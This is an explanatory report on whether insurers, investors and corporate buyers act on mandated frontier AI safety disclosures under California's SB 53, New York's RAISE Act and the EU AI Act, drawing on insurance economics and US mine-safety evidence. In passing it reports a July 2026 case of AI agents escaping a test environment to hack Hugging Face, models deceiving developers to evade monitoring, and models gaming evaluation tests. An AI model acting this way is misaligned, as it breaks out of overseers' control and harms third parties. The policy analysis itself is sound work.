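# Do Investors, Insurers and Enterprise Customers Use Mandated AI Safety Disclosures?

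## What frontier AI laws make public and who can read it

Frontier AI disclosure laws apply to the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies, usually called frontier developers, must explain publicly how they manage severe risks, and must report serious safety incidents to a government office. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect a year later, the European Union has its own rules under the AI Act, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

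Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for governments and the public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the claims. The act's opening legislative findings mention consumers, competition and public trust, but not investors or insurers.

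Anyone can read a published document, though, including people who control money that developers need. Investors set the price of capital, meaning the share of the company they want for a given sum or the interest they charge on a loan. They first carry out due diligence, the checks an investor, lender or buyer makes before committing money. In underwriting, insurers decide whether to cover a risk, at what premium and on what conditions. Corporate customers choose between suppliers and negotiate contract terms, such as who pays if a model leaks confidential data. If these groups charged more or walked away when a developer's safety disclosures looked poor, carelessness would cost the developer money. A large enough cost could slow the developer's scaling, the growth of its spending on computing power, data and research to build more capable models. All of this depends on these groups being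 able to read the information.

### California: public frameworks, confidential incident reports

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

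The company must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, which developers already issue with a new model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards, can serve as this report.

Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, where those concerns permit, describe what kind of material they removed and why. An underwriter or lender could use those descriptions as a list of things to ask for in private.

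California's frontier AI law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents, so an insurer has no right to them under that act. The same exemption covers the summaries that large developers send Cal OES, by default every three months, on catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. Cal OES invites confidential submissions of both on its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. State officials may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the AI law gives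 no such access to insurers, investors or customers.

Outsiders can expect an annual incident summary, which Cal OES must produce from 1 January 2027 using anonymised and aggregated information. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues say in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a client memorandum from the law firm Skadden, that the office will publish the summary. The statute names only the Legislature and the Governor as recipients, but the summary would probably appear in the office's public list, *Reports to the Legislature*. SB 53 therefore gave investors and insurers no official incident record during 2026. From 2027 they may see totals that don't name companies, which are of little help in deciding whether to fund or insure a particular one.

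The totals will also leave out a great deal, because the act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft or alteration of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of loss of control of a model. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the act ties that term to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An insurer would want to know about a $20 million loss at a customer's business, but such a loss could easily fall outside all four categories. The act also excludes losses in equity value from its definition of property damage, so a collapse in a developer's share price, the loss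 that investors fear most directly, cannot make an event reportable.

The first prominent case to test the definition came within months, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI then asked for a wider law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

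Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have given outside readers more information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the concessions made to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure, and limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Any serious financial loss from poor disclosure would therefore have to come mostly from sources other than the fine.

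The records exemption limits what the state must release, but nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from giving its own incident report to an insurer or lender under a confidentiality agreement. An insurer could make this a condition of cover, but whether insurers and lenders get access depends on their bargaining power.

### New York, the European Union and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's law but is now close to it. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment's findings, on the New York State Senate website, name the government and the public as the audience for disclosure, in wording close to California's. Large developers must publish their safety protocols. Morrison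 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the revenue threshold at $500 million, as in California, and the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to New York's Department of Financial Services, and they must file a statement with the department that includes their ownership if they are privately held, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The department also supervises insurance companies, which are among the firms with the most use for incident reports, but this gives them no access to the reports. IRMI, a publisher of reference material for the insurance trade, notes that incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public-records law, and that the first anonymised annual report is due from 1 January 2028.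 The regulator may add reporting or publication duties without new legislation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment removed a requirement for third-party audits.

The European rules give the regulator more information but guarantee less public disclosure. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The recipients are bound by confidentiality rules. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the accompanying voluntary code of practice. Those who sign the code send the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may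 remove sensitive commercial information.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to one group of commercial readers, the companies that build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation covers matters such as the model's capabilities, limitations, technical integration and training data. It helps these companies use the model properly but contains little information about how often the model causes losses.

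| Document | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where risk requires it |
| Report on each new model | Public, with summaries of risk assessments | Public, on California's pattern | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where risk requires it |
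| Individual incident reports | State authorities | State authorities | AI Office and national authorities |
| Anonymised incident summary | Duty begins 1 January 2027 | Duty begins 1 January 2028 | No date in the Act |

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An audit could provide an outsider's judgement on whether a developer does what it has promised, which the developer's own framework cannot. A full report with findings would be very useful to an underwriter and a bare statement of compliance much less so, but insurers and investors may not receive the full report. The duty starts in 2028, so there are no Illinois audits to use yet.

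California may follow. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026 for mandatory independent testing and wider incident reporting. He has already signed two related bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Audits would add verification, but they would not by themselves give commercial readers more to read.

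### Mandated disclosures, voluntary accounts and risk factors

When a bank or an insurer reacts to news about AI safety, the news often comes from a document that disclosure laws did not require, so the reaction can't always be credited to those laws. SB 53 mandates the safety framework and summaries of risk assessments. A developer's blog post about a security failure is voluntary unless some other duty applies. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face hack was voluntary for the purposes of SB 53, given the state's view that the event was not reportable.

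Securities law requires a different kind of document. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must describe the material factors that make the investment risky, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Lawyers call these descriptions risk factors, and Anthropic's prospectus contains them. They cover risks to the investment, which only partly overlap with risks to the public. For example, a delayed product launch can be material to shareholders without endangering the public.

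Safety frameworks and securities filings also carry different remedies for false statements. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, including voluntary ones, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and private parties cannot sue over non-compliance, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A false framework may still violate other laws; Kumayama and colleagues mention California's False Advertising Law. Shareholders, by contrast, can sue under federal securities law when a registration statement contains a material misstatement. An investor therefore has good reason to read the prospectus more closely than the safety framework, even where both describe the same hazard.

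Some documents combine mandatory and voluntary disclosures. A system card, for example, can contain both the summaries that SB 53 requires and test results that the developer chose to add. If an investor cites a system card, that alone does not show whether the law played any role, especially since leading developers published such cards before any law required them.

### What a reader gets from Anthropic's framework

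Anthropic is a fairly clear example because it keeps its mandated and voluntary documents separate. It published its SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect. By Anthropic's summary, the framework describes how the company assesses and limits risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from AI sabotage and loss of control. It also sets out tiers of model capability and the company's approach to safeguards, protecting model weights and responding to incidents. The older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considers best practice, and may exceed or differ from the legal requirements.

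A reader of the framework learns how the company intends to behave and can hold it to that, since SB 53 makes it a violation for a company not to follow its own framework. This is somewhat useful to a customer's procurement team because it shows that the supplier has procedures and gives the team something specific to ask about. Comparing suppliers is harder because, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Two developers can therefore define their thresholds differently and both comply.

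The simplest insurance price starts with how often a loss occurs (frequency) multiplied by its average cost (severity). If 2 of every 100 insured companies suffer a loss in a given year, and the average loss is $5 million, expected claims are $100,000 per company. The insurer then adds its expenses, a profit and a margin for uncertainty. The disclosures SB 53 requires need not include frequency or severity. System cards come closer, because they report how a model performed in tests. But to estimate claims from a test failure rate, an insurer would also need to know how many customers use the model, for what tasks, how often their own controls catch a failure, and what an uncaught failure costs. The state's annual summary could help with frequency if it counted incidents, but at SB 53's thresholds the count may be close to zero, and the law does not require figures on how widely the models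 are used.

The mandated documents concern catastrophes, but a corporate buyer is more likely to be harmed by a wrong answer sent to a client, a leaked file or a day without service. The buyer would want test data for its own kind of use and notice of incidents too small to be reported to the state.

Readable material therefore exists, but it describes procedures better than losses. It can influence a developer only if four conditions are met. The people deciding whether to invest, insure or buy must be able to read it. They must actually read it rather than rely on press reports, questionnaires and the developer's sales staff. Reading it must change the price they charge or the terms they demand. Finally, those changes must cost the developer enough to affect its scaling.

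## Theory: how insurers, investors and buyers could discipline a developer

Governments often turn to disclosure where a rule, tax or subsidy would be impractical. They make companies publish standardised information about a specific risk but let the companies decide what to do about it. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, call this targeted transparency. Examples include calorie counts on menus and star ratings for car safety. The approach works only if other people use the information in ways that give the company a reason to change.

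### How publication is supposed to change conduct

For disclosure to reduce risk, several steps have to happen in order, which Weil and colleagues call the action cycle. First, the company has to publish the information. Users then have to see it, understand it and let it affect their choices. The company has to notice the change and respond by reducing the risk, not merely by looking better on paper.

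A US expert committee applied this idea to medical errors, which it wanted to halve within five years, according to *Full Disclosure*, a book by the same three scholars. The book's closing chapter, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, explains that the errors and their causes varied too much for national rules to help. The committee therefore recommended that hospitals publish errors that caused death or serious injury. Patients could then choose safer hospitals, and managers would have a new reason to prevent errors.

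A disclosure will not discipline a developer if one reader looks at it once. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, studied eight major policies and argued that the information must become part of the everyday decisions of both those who use it and those who disclose it. An AI insurer, for example, could request particular results from a developer's system card on its application form and use them in its pricing formula. The developer could make an executive responsible for finding out why a premium rose or a customer left. If a lender charges slightly more without giving a reason, the developer learns very little about what to fix.

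Disclosure suits some risks better than others. *Transparency Policies*, a policy brief by Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), lists six conditions that favour it, and frontier AI clearly meets two. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and they can reduce risk if given a reason to, for example by testing for longer before a release. Two more conditions are that people agree on how to measure the risk and that companies can communicate it simply. Neither holds yet, since California's law prescribes no standard measures. Users must also be willing and able to act on what is disclosed, which underwriters are more likely to be than shoppers.

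The sixth condition, that uneven results are acceptable, is the one frontier AI meets least well. Congress banned leaded petrol, rather than requiring labels showing the lead content and leaving the choice to drivers, because some communities would otherwise have stayed more exposed than others. Catastrophic AI risk has the same problem. A bank that buys only from careful developers is not protected if a careless developer's model helps someone attack the power grid.

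Disclosure can also change conduct before any user responds. Some chemical companies cut their toxic emissions when they learned they would have to publish them, according to research that Weil and colleagues cite. But companies may improve only what they have to report. Hospitals that must publish some measures of patient safety may neglect the others, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. A developer could likewise train a model to do well on the tests in its system card without making it safer in use.

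### Why critics expect disclosure to fail

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think that mandated disclosure hardly ever achieves its purpose. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) traces the failures to the politics behind disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that must comply, and people's limited ability to use the information they receive. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) argues that lawmakers should instead decide which problems need a serious response and look for a response that would help.

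Supporters of targeted transparency concede part of this. Fung, Graham and Weil analysed eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its users. They conclude that design matters, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that better design will not help. A reviewer in *The Regulatory Review* accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreaching in their book and ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

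*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, another reply to the two critics, argues that the test of a disclosure law's success should depend on whether its aims are static or dynamic. A law might fail to help any single buyer choose between products and still lead companies to make better ones. Mutual funds may be an example. Most investors never read a fund's disclosures, but interviews with fund professionals suggest that the duty to write them protects investors by changing what happens inside the fund (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures*, 2026). If AI safety frameworks work this way, developers could become more careful without any investor or insurer reading them, so better conduct after SB 53 would not prove that markets had responded to it.

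The critics' point about comprehension is weaker here because it concerns fine print that ordinary people click past, while underwriters, credit analysts and procurement lawyers read difficult documents for a living. The critics' point about incentives is harder to answer, because these professionals mostly read what is relevant to their own losses.

### Which risks buyers and investors have reason to punish

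Buyers care about failures that hurt them, which economists call product accidents. One example is an AI model inventing facts in a client report. Harm to outsiders, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, is a non-product accident.

Competition already gives developers a reason to prevent many product accidents. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a developer would win customers if it stopped its models inventing facts. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research. In the economic models that Trout reviews, sellers take less care when buyers are less able to judge a product's safety. Business customers find the safety of AI particularly hard to judge because the systems are complex and change fast, so better information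 could help them.

However, the mandated disclosures mostly concern catastrophes, which buyers have less reason to act on. Buyers gain little from a safeguard against a rare disaster that would mainly hurt other people, so paying for one brings a developer few sales.

Investors have a financial claim on the developer, so they lose from harm to outsiders only if it costs the developer money through court rulings, regulatory action or lost customers. Lenders have more reason to worry than shareholders, because a lender earns only a fixed return if the company does well but can lose the loan if it does badly. Venture investors may even encourage more risk-taking. They make most of their profit from a few huge successes, so they reward the rapid growth and boldness that Trout counts among the causes of too little caution.

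### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer that covers a developer's liability has promised to pay for harm to others, so it has a direct reason to prevent that harm. Legal scholars call this pressure "regulation by insurance". Omri Ben-Shahar is one of its leading defenders, although he dismisses mandated disclosure. He and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators because both have to estimate harm, judge safety measures and monitor behaviour.

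Insurers have four main ways to influence a customer:

- Under risk-based pricing, a safer customer pays a lower premium. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, adjusts its prices with a score from engineering inspections.
- Conditions of cover oblige the customer to adopt a safeguard before the policy starts. Many cyber insurers require a second proof of identity at login.
- Inspection lets the insurer check what the customer really does. In a US study that Trout cites, drivers who chose monitoring in return for a possible discount then became 30 per cent safer.
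- Refusal leaves the customer to carry the risk alone, and may stop it from trading if a law or a contract requires cover.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on a safeguard that cuts its expected losses by $20 million. Without insurance, it gains $15 million. With full cover at a fixed premium, it would spend $5 million and the insurer would keep the whole saving, so the developer has no financial reason to act. If reliable disclosure let the insurer see the safeguard, the insurer could lower the premium by $10 million, leaving the developer $5 million ahead and itself $10 million ahead.

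Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect. It can arise only where companies are already too careless, because an insurer cannot improve on a company that takes the right amount of care.

### The conditions for success and how frontier AI fares

Trout gives several reasons to expect frontier developers to take too little care. They are racing for market share, and their rivals also benefit from the safety research they fund. They share a reputation, so one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. These pressures are strongest for catastrophic non-product accidents, which is where Trout sees the most room for insurers to help. For everyday product failures, competition and existing liability already do much to encourage care.

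Insurers may not take up that opportunity. The table lists the conditions that Trout's review of other industries suggests matter and, drawing on the same article, how far frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | What favours loss prevention | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | A few large companies that can supply good information | Favourable: few developers work at the frontier |
| Size of policy | Large sums at stake with one customer, above roughly $100 million | Poor by default: standard policies leave out most catastrophes |
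| Predictability | A type of loss that insurers know about, even if its frequency is uncertain | Poor: almost no loss data and rapid technical change |
| Law | Clear, stable and strict liability | Poor: almost no relevant court decisions |
| Insurer | A specialist, ideally a mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own) | Mixed: specialists exist, but for small and medium product failures |
| Insurance market | Few competitors, so that an insurer keeps the gains from its own safety work | Open: depends on what lawmakers require |

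Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Under the more common negligence standard, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so an insurer can save money by helping its customer hide or dispute evidence of carelessness. Strict liability leaves less to dispute, so the insurer gains more by investing in preventing accidents.

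Predictability is the condition that public disclosure could most easily improve. Trout concludes from case studies of nuclear, cyber, terrorism and pandemic cover that insurers price a risk fairly well once they know it exists, even when they are unsure how likely it is. They suffered ruinous losses from events they had not considered at all, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Underwriters who read a safety framework describing how a developer might lose control of a model would at least learn of that possibility, though not how probable it is.

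### A proposal for compulsory catastrophe cover

Trout does not expect this insurance to appear on its own, because overconfident companies buy too little of it and insurers dislike new risks that could ruin them. Trout therefore proposes a legal requirement that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover, and insurers could not exclude events such as infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Developers would have to use insurers with strong credit ratings and could not use pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

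The ban on captives matters because the largest technology companies could otherwise insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would keep the premiums in the group and avoid independent inspection. Trout contrasts the proposal with a broad requirement for about $100 million of cover across many AI companies and many kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for that business, put little effort into each customer and wait until claims came in to work out what to charge.

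Insurers who spoke to Trout suggested that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit per year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million, in which case governments would have to encourage developers to set up a mutual insurer, and threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if no mutual was formed.

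Trout's model for this is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer now requires membership and uses the inspections when it sets premiums. The precedent is encouraging, but American Nuclear Insurers already covered the operators' liability before the accident and did not prevent it. Trout acknowledges this and takes it as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers with outside shareholders. Federal regulators could also revoke a plant's licence, so the safety gains since then cannot all be credited to insurance.

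If developers had to carry insurance, their insurers would depend less on public disclosures than investors do today. They could demand full test results and incident reports as a condition of cover, and a mutual insurer could borrow engineers from the developers. Public disclosures would still help insurers decide what to ask for.

### Can insurers measure the risk, and will developers have to pay?

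Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can discipline AI developers. They studied cyber insurance, where insurers often relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a customer that improved its security might not pay less. They expect insurers to have even more difficulty with many AI risks, because companies can keep incidents private and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They make an exception for visible and frequent harms, such as self-driving car crashes. For other risks, they fear that insurers will help customers avoid lawsuits without reducing the danger.

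Trout replies that an insurer can require a safeguard, such as protection against malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads, even if the insurer cannot calculate the right discount. But the insurer still has to know which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers know this.

Trout also replies that a premium based on a developer's size still makes growth more expensive, even if a careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size. This would work like a tax on activity and might slow a developer slightly, but it would not require the insurer to read a safety framework.

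Schwarcz and Wolff welcome SB 53 because mandatory reporting could produce the data that insurers lack. The law as passed will produce it slowly at best, because it keeps individual reports confidential and covers only very serious incidents.

Another objection is that insurance depends on liability law. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Gabriel Weil (not David Weil, who studies transparency) and Arnold (2025) argue that a company has no reason to insure against liability if it does not expect courts to hold it liable. Compulsory insurance does not solve the problem, because if victims cannot win compensation, the insurer has few claims to pay and its premiums stop reflecting the real danger. Trout largely agrees, writing that the reach of liability determines how far regulation by insurance can extend.

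Weil and Arnold also think that disclosure alone is not enough to discipline a developer. They compare it with climate policy, where decades of good information about warming did not make fossil fuel companies pay for the damage. Information can improve the contract between a developer and its corporate customers by helping them agree on who will bear a loss. The victims of a non-product accident have no contract with the developer, so they cannot bargain in this way.

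Weil and Arnold favour liability because developers know their own systems best and can find the cheapest precautions without a regulator or insurer having to identify them. Schwarcz and Wolff think that developers will pass the cost to insurers who can't tell good precautions from bad ones. Both could be right in different cases. Liability gives a developer the strongest incentive to take precautions when it keeps much of the risk, through a large deductible or a low limit on its cover. The incentive is weaker when the developer has passed the risk to an insurer for a premium that doesn't depend on its conduct.

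### Losses that strike many policyholders at once

Insurers normally rely on accidents happening separately. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies that each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year, it expects 10 claims costing $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, it will see more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, so $200 million will nearly always cover a year's claims.

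Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and a single fault in it would affect them all. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. It has to hold far more capital for the same average loss, so it will charge more, cap what it pays or refuse to cover them.

Because only a few companies supply the leading models, a failure in one model can cause losses for many insured customers at once, which Schwarcz and Wolff regard as a serious limit on AI insurance. Disclosure can show an insurer how many of its customers depend on one model, if someone publishes or asks for that information. The insurer can then limit its exposure to that model, but the customers it still covers could all suffer losses together. Trout's mandate would put the developer's own liability into one large policy, where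 the insurer at least knows which company to inspect. The insurers of the developer's customers would still be exposed to these shared losses.

### Harms larger than the developer's assets

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the damages it might owe. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance in a given year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm that year is $10 billion. The developer can lose only $100 billion, so its expected payment is at most $1 billion. Other people bear at least $9 billion of the expected harm.

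The general formula is:

expected payment = p × q × the smaller of H and A

Here p is the probability of the disaster, q is the chance that the developer has to pay if it happens, H is the size of the harm, and A is the developer's assets plus any insurance. The $1 billion figure assumes that q is 1, meaning that victims always win. If they would win only three times in ten, the expected payment falls to $300 million, which illustrates Weil and Arnold's objection.

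| Situation | Expected harm | Developer and insurer's expected payment, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| With $2 billion of insurance added | $10 billion | $1.02 billion |
| With $20 billion of insurance added | $10 billion | $1.2 billion |
| With a safeguard that halves the probability | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which is 2 per cent of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. In this example, the case for compulsory cover therefore rests almost entirely on what the insurer makes the developer do, rather than on the money it adds.

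Suppose the safeguard in the last row costs $2 billion. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so society should want it. But the developer saves at most $0.5 billion in expected payments, so it would lose money by adopting the safeguard. Perfect disclosure would not change this, because the developer already knows the probability of harm and still cannot lose more than it owns.

Disclosure can correct what outsiders believe. Investors who put the chance of disaster at 0.2 per cent would expect the company to lose $0.2 billion a year. If they learn that the true figure is 1 per cent, their estimate rises to $1 billion, and they may ask for a higher return. Published documents could also raise q, by giving victims evidence that the developer knew of a danger. Neither change raises A, so the remaining $9 billion stays outside the market. Governments would need another instrument to address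 it, such as a ban or a charge on the risk itself. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the state could act as insurer of last resort and charge developers for disasters too large for private cover.

The example leaves out expected future profits, which owners care about a great deal. Trout criticises simple models of limited assets for this reason, and doubts that insolvency is the main cause of carelessness among large AI developers. Suppose investors value the same developer at $500 billion, mostly for profits it has yet to earn, and a disaster would wipe out all of it. Halving a 1 per cent annual risk would then save the owners $2.5 billion a year in expected losses, so the $2 billion safeguard would be worth buying. Investors who believed the risk was only 0.2 per cent would expect to save just $0.5 billion and would oppose the expense. Here accurate disclosure could change the decision,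 provided that investors read it, believe it and do not expect the government to rescue the company.

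## Evidence from other industries: mine safety and cybersecurity

Researchers have studied safety disclosure for longer in mining and cybersecurity than in AI, and US mining offers the more encouraging results. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, and left the details to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), companies that operate mines must list safety violations, legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a Form 8-K, the notice that listed companies use for important news, when they receive certain orders from the federal mine inspectorate. The main one is an imminent danger order, which stops work in part of a mine until the company removes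 the hazard.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

Almost all of this information was already public, because the inspectorate had published the same records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could therefore measure the effect of repeating public information in financial reports.

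The study compared mines whose owners file reports with the SEC, and so had to make the new disclosures, with mines whose owners do not. The sample for safety citations ran from 2002 to 2013 and had 2,726 mines under the rule and 23,533 outside it. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how safety records changed at mines under the rule and subtracts the change at the other mines over the same years. If injuries fell by 20 per cent at mines under the rule and by 8 per cent elsewhere, the method would attribute only the difference of 12 percentage points to the rule.

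Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent relative to the comparison mines. Serious injuries, meaning those that led to at least a week off work, permanent disability or death, fell by 13 per cent. Mines under the rule averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 people, so the drop is roughly one serious injury a year for every 500 workers.

Minor citations fell along with serious ones. If inspectors had simply been downgrading serious violations to keep them out of financial reports, minor citations would have risen.

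As safety improved, coal output per hour of work fell by 7.1 per cent at mines under the rule, relative to the others. Christensen and colleagues assume that labour costs are about 12.5 per cent of a coal mine's revenue, so the lost output raised costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. Their abstract mistakenly gives 0.9 per cent as the fall in productivity, which was about eight times larger. The same error appears in *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, where three of the four researchers work. Disclosure can evidently slow production, although here it raised costs by less than 1 per cent of revenue.

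### Why known facts could still matter

Public records are of little use to an investor who can't connect them to a company. The inspectorate's database lists each mine separately, often under a subsidiary's name. The Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming, for example, belongs to Bridger Coal Company. PacifiCorp, a Berkshire Hathaway subsidiary, owns two-thirds of that company. Before the rule, a Berkshire Hathaway shareholder would have had to trace each mine's ownership. Now the annual report lists all the mines in one table. Senior executives also certify the company's financial reports, which brings the safety record to their attention every quarter.

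Investors appear to have noticed the change, judging by share prices. Christensen and colleagues measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that general market movements do not explain. When imminent danger orders appeared only on the inspectorate's website, the average abnormal return over five trading days was close to zero. Once companies also had to file a Form 8-K, it was −0.70 per cent. A company's first such filing brought an average two-day fall of about 2 per cent, and later ones about half a per cent. These results are fairly weak, since several are significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect this large up to one time in ten.

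Mutual funds also cut their holdings by 0.7 per cent more in quarters when a company received an imminent danger order than in other quarters, and by a further 0.9 per cent when the company also filed a Form 8-K. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing cut their holdings by much more, but they owned only about 0.3 per cent of the average company.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks on their own websites. A developer's website is more like the mine inspectorate's database than an annual report, and the database alone had no visible effect on share prices. The mining evidence therefore supports putting safety information in financial filings more than it supports publication in general.

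It is less certain that investors caused the fall in injuries. The published version of *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) calls greater awareness of safety issues a likely explanation. But the working paper acknowledges that it can't measure other explanations, such as managers protecting their own reputations. For example, an executive who has to sign a report listing dangerous mines may make them safer before any shareholder complains.

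### Doubts about the mining result

The disaster itself could have made mines safer. Gowrisankaran and colleagues' *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at other mines in the same state were 18 to 80 per cent lower in the second year after a disaster, and productivity was 11 per cent lower. Both changes closely resemble the effects that Christensen's team attributes to disclosure.

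The comparison mines partly address this problem, because the explosion alarmed their owners too. Christensen and colleagues also examined the aftermath of the 2006 Sago mine disaster, which led to a safety law covering every US mine. Mines owned by SEC-registered companies responded no differently from the others. The Upper Big Branch explosion could explain the later gap only if it frightened those companies more than private ones, which Sago had not done.

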